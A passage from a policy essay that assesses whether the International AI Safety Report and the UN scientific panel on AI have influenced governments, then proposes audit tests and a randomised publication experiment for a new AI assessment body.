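Officials have praised the Safety Report, but examples of it influencing decisions are rare. Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said the 2026 edition provides a strong evidence base for the right decisions, according to Vietnam Investment Review's *International report maps AI safety landscape*. That statement came from a press release by the report's own office, and the British government provides the report's secretariat.

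A better example comes from California, where the *California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), written by experts whom the governor had asked for advice, cited the Safety Report. Legislators referred to the experts' recommendations in the text of SB 53, which connects the Safety Report to a binding law. But the experts drew on many other sources, so they might have given the same advice without the Safety Report.

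The UN Panel released its preliminary report on 1 July 2026, five days before the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance opened in Geneva. Guterres told governments "do not wait" (UN News, *'The science is here'*). Delegations from 163 countries attended the Dialogue, including over 60 ministers (CADE, *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs' Summary finally published*). Participants discussed the Panel's findings in four thematic groups (eTrade for all). The European Union said the Dialogue would have to rest on a credible, independent scientific baseline (EEAS, *The EU at the AI for Good 2026 Summit*).

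The co-chairs then identified four areas of emerging agreement, summarised in the UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*. The first is that AI could help development if countries weigh its risks and build capacity. The second is that poorer countries need investment and technology. The third is that developers and governments must consider human rights, especially those of children, throughout an AI system's life. The fourth is that no government, company or institution can govern AI alone. None of these points commits a government to a particular safeguard, law or deadline.

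The Panel had stressed several of the same subjects, but this is weak evidence of its influence, because governments may have agreed in July on what they already wanted. The UN had been consulting governments and others since January and had received more than 1,500 written submissions. In their submissions, governments ranked capacity-building first, while most other groups ranked safety first, according to IT-Online's *UN calls for safe and inclusive AI that benefits all* (2026).

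The Global Network Initiative reported that participants at a side event in Geneva concluded that international AI forums don't show how contributions shape the outcome. In *First Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026), the South Centre, an organisation of developing countries, asked for financing and measurable progress. Before the meeting, Rebecca Finlay, who heads the non-profit Partnership on AI, had suggested a test of success in *AI Will Affect Everyone's Future. Its Governance Can't Belong to a Few* (2026). Her test was whether the meeting produced a shared commitment to building scientific consensus, which governments could make without changing any laws.

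In China, Fudan University's *First Report of the UN Independent International Scientific Panel on AI Released* (2026) welcomed the Panel's report as a move from competing opinions to shared evidence. Acceptance in both China and Europe is valuable for a body that needs data from many countries. So far, though, there is much more public evidence that governments have noticed the report than that they have used it. Five months is a short time to change a law, although a company could change a filter in that time.

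### Testing the body after three years

The founders should decide how to test the body's work before it publishes its first report, and hire outsiders to run the tests. The thresholds below are only suggestions.

| Question | Test | Sign of trouble |
|---|---|---|
| Can others reproduce the scores? | An outside team rescores 100 randomly chosen entries | Fewer than 85 match |
| Are the confidence labels accurate? | Auditors check forecasts whose outcomes are now known | Well under 90% of "very likely" forecasts came true |
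| Does the body notice when things get worse? | Auditors list weakened safeguards and dropped promises that other people found | The body had recorded fewer than half of them |
| Do the scores withstand pressure? | Auditors read every change that followed a complaint | Any change without new evidence |
| Does anyone use the findings? | Auditors trace decisions back to individual findings | No confirmed case in three years |

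Auditors should be careful when drawing conclusions from a small number of forecasts. If the body has made 20 "very likely" forecasts and each had a 90% chance of coming true, 16 or fewer would still come true about 13% of the time.

To judge whether a finding was used, auditors should look for a decision that would have been different without it, and ask to see the drafts from before and after the finding. Downloads and citations should not count as use. Suppose a health ministry planned to buy a chatbot, read that no outsider had tested its safeguards, and made an outside test a condition of the contract. The two versions of the contract would be good evidence of use.

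To test whether its scores change behaviour, the body could also choose at random which ones to publish first, which Kelley and Simmons could not do. It might assess 60 countries that have no rule for reporting AI incidents, then publish the results for 30 of them immediately and the rest a year later. If 9 of the first 30 adopted a rule within the year and 6 of the others did, the difference would be 10 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 22 points. The experiment could therefore detect only a large effect, such as the one in the trafficking study. If 36% of the published group and 10% of the unpublished group acted, the difference of 26 points would exceed its margin of error of about 20. The body should never delay a warning about an urgent danger for such an experiment.

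The founders should also decide in advance how to respond to the results. If the scores are accurate but nobody uses them, the body should ask officials which decisions they face and change what it measures. If governments use the scores but outsiders can't reproduce them, the problem is more urgent, and the body should stop publishing those scores until it corrects them.
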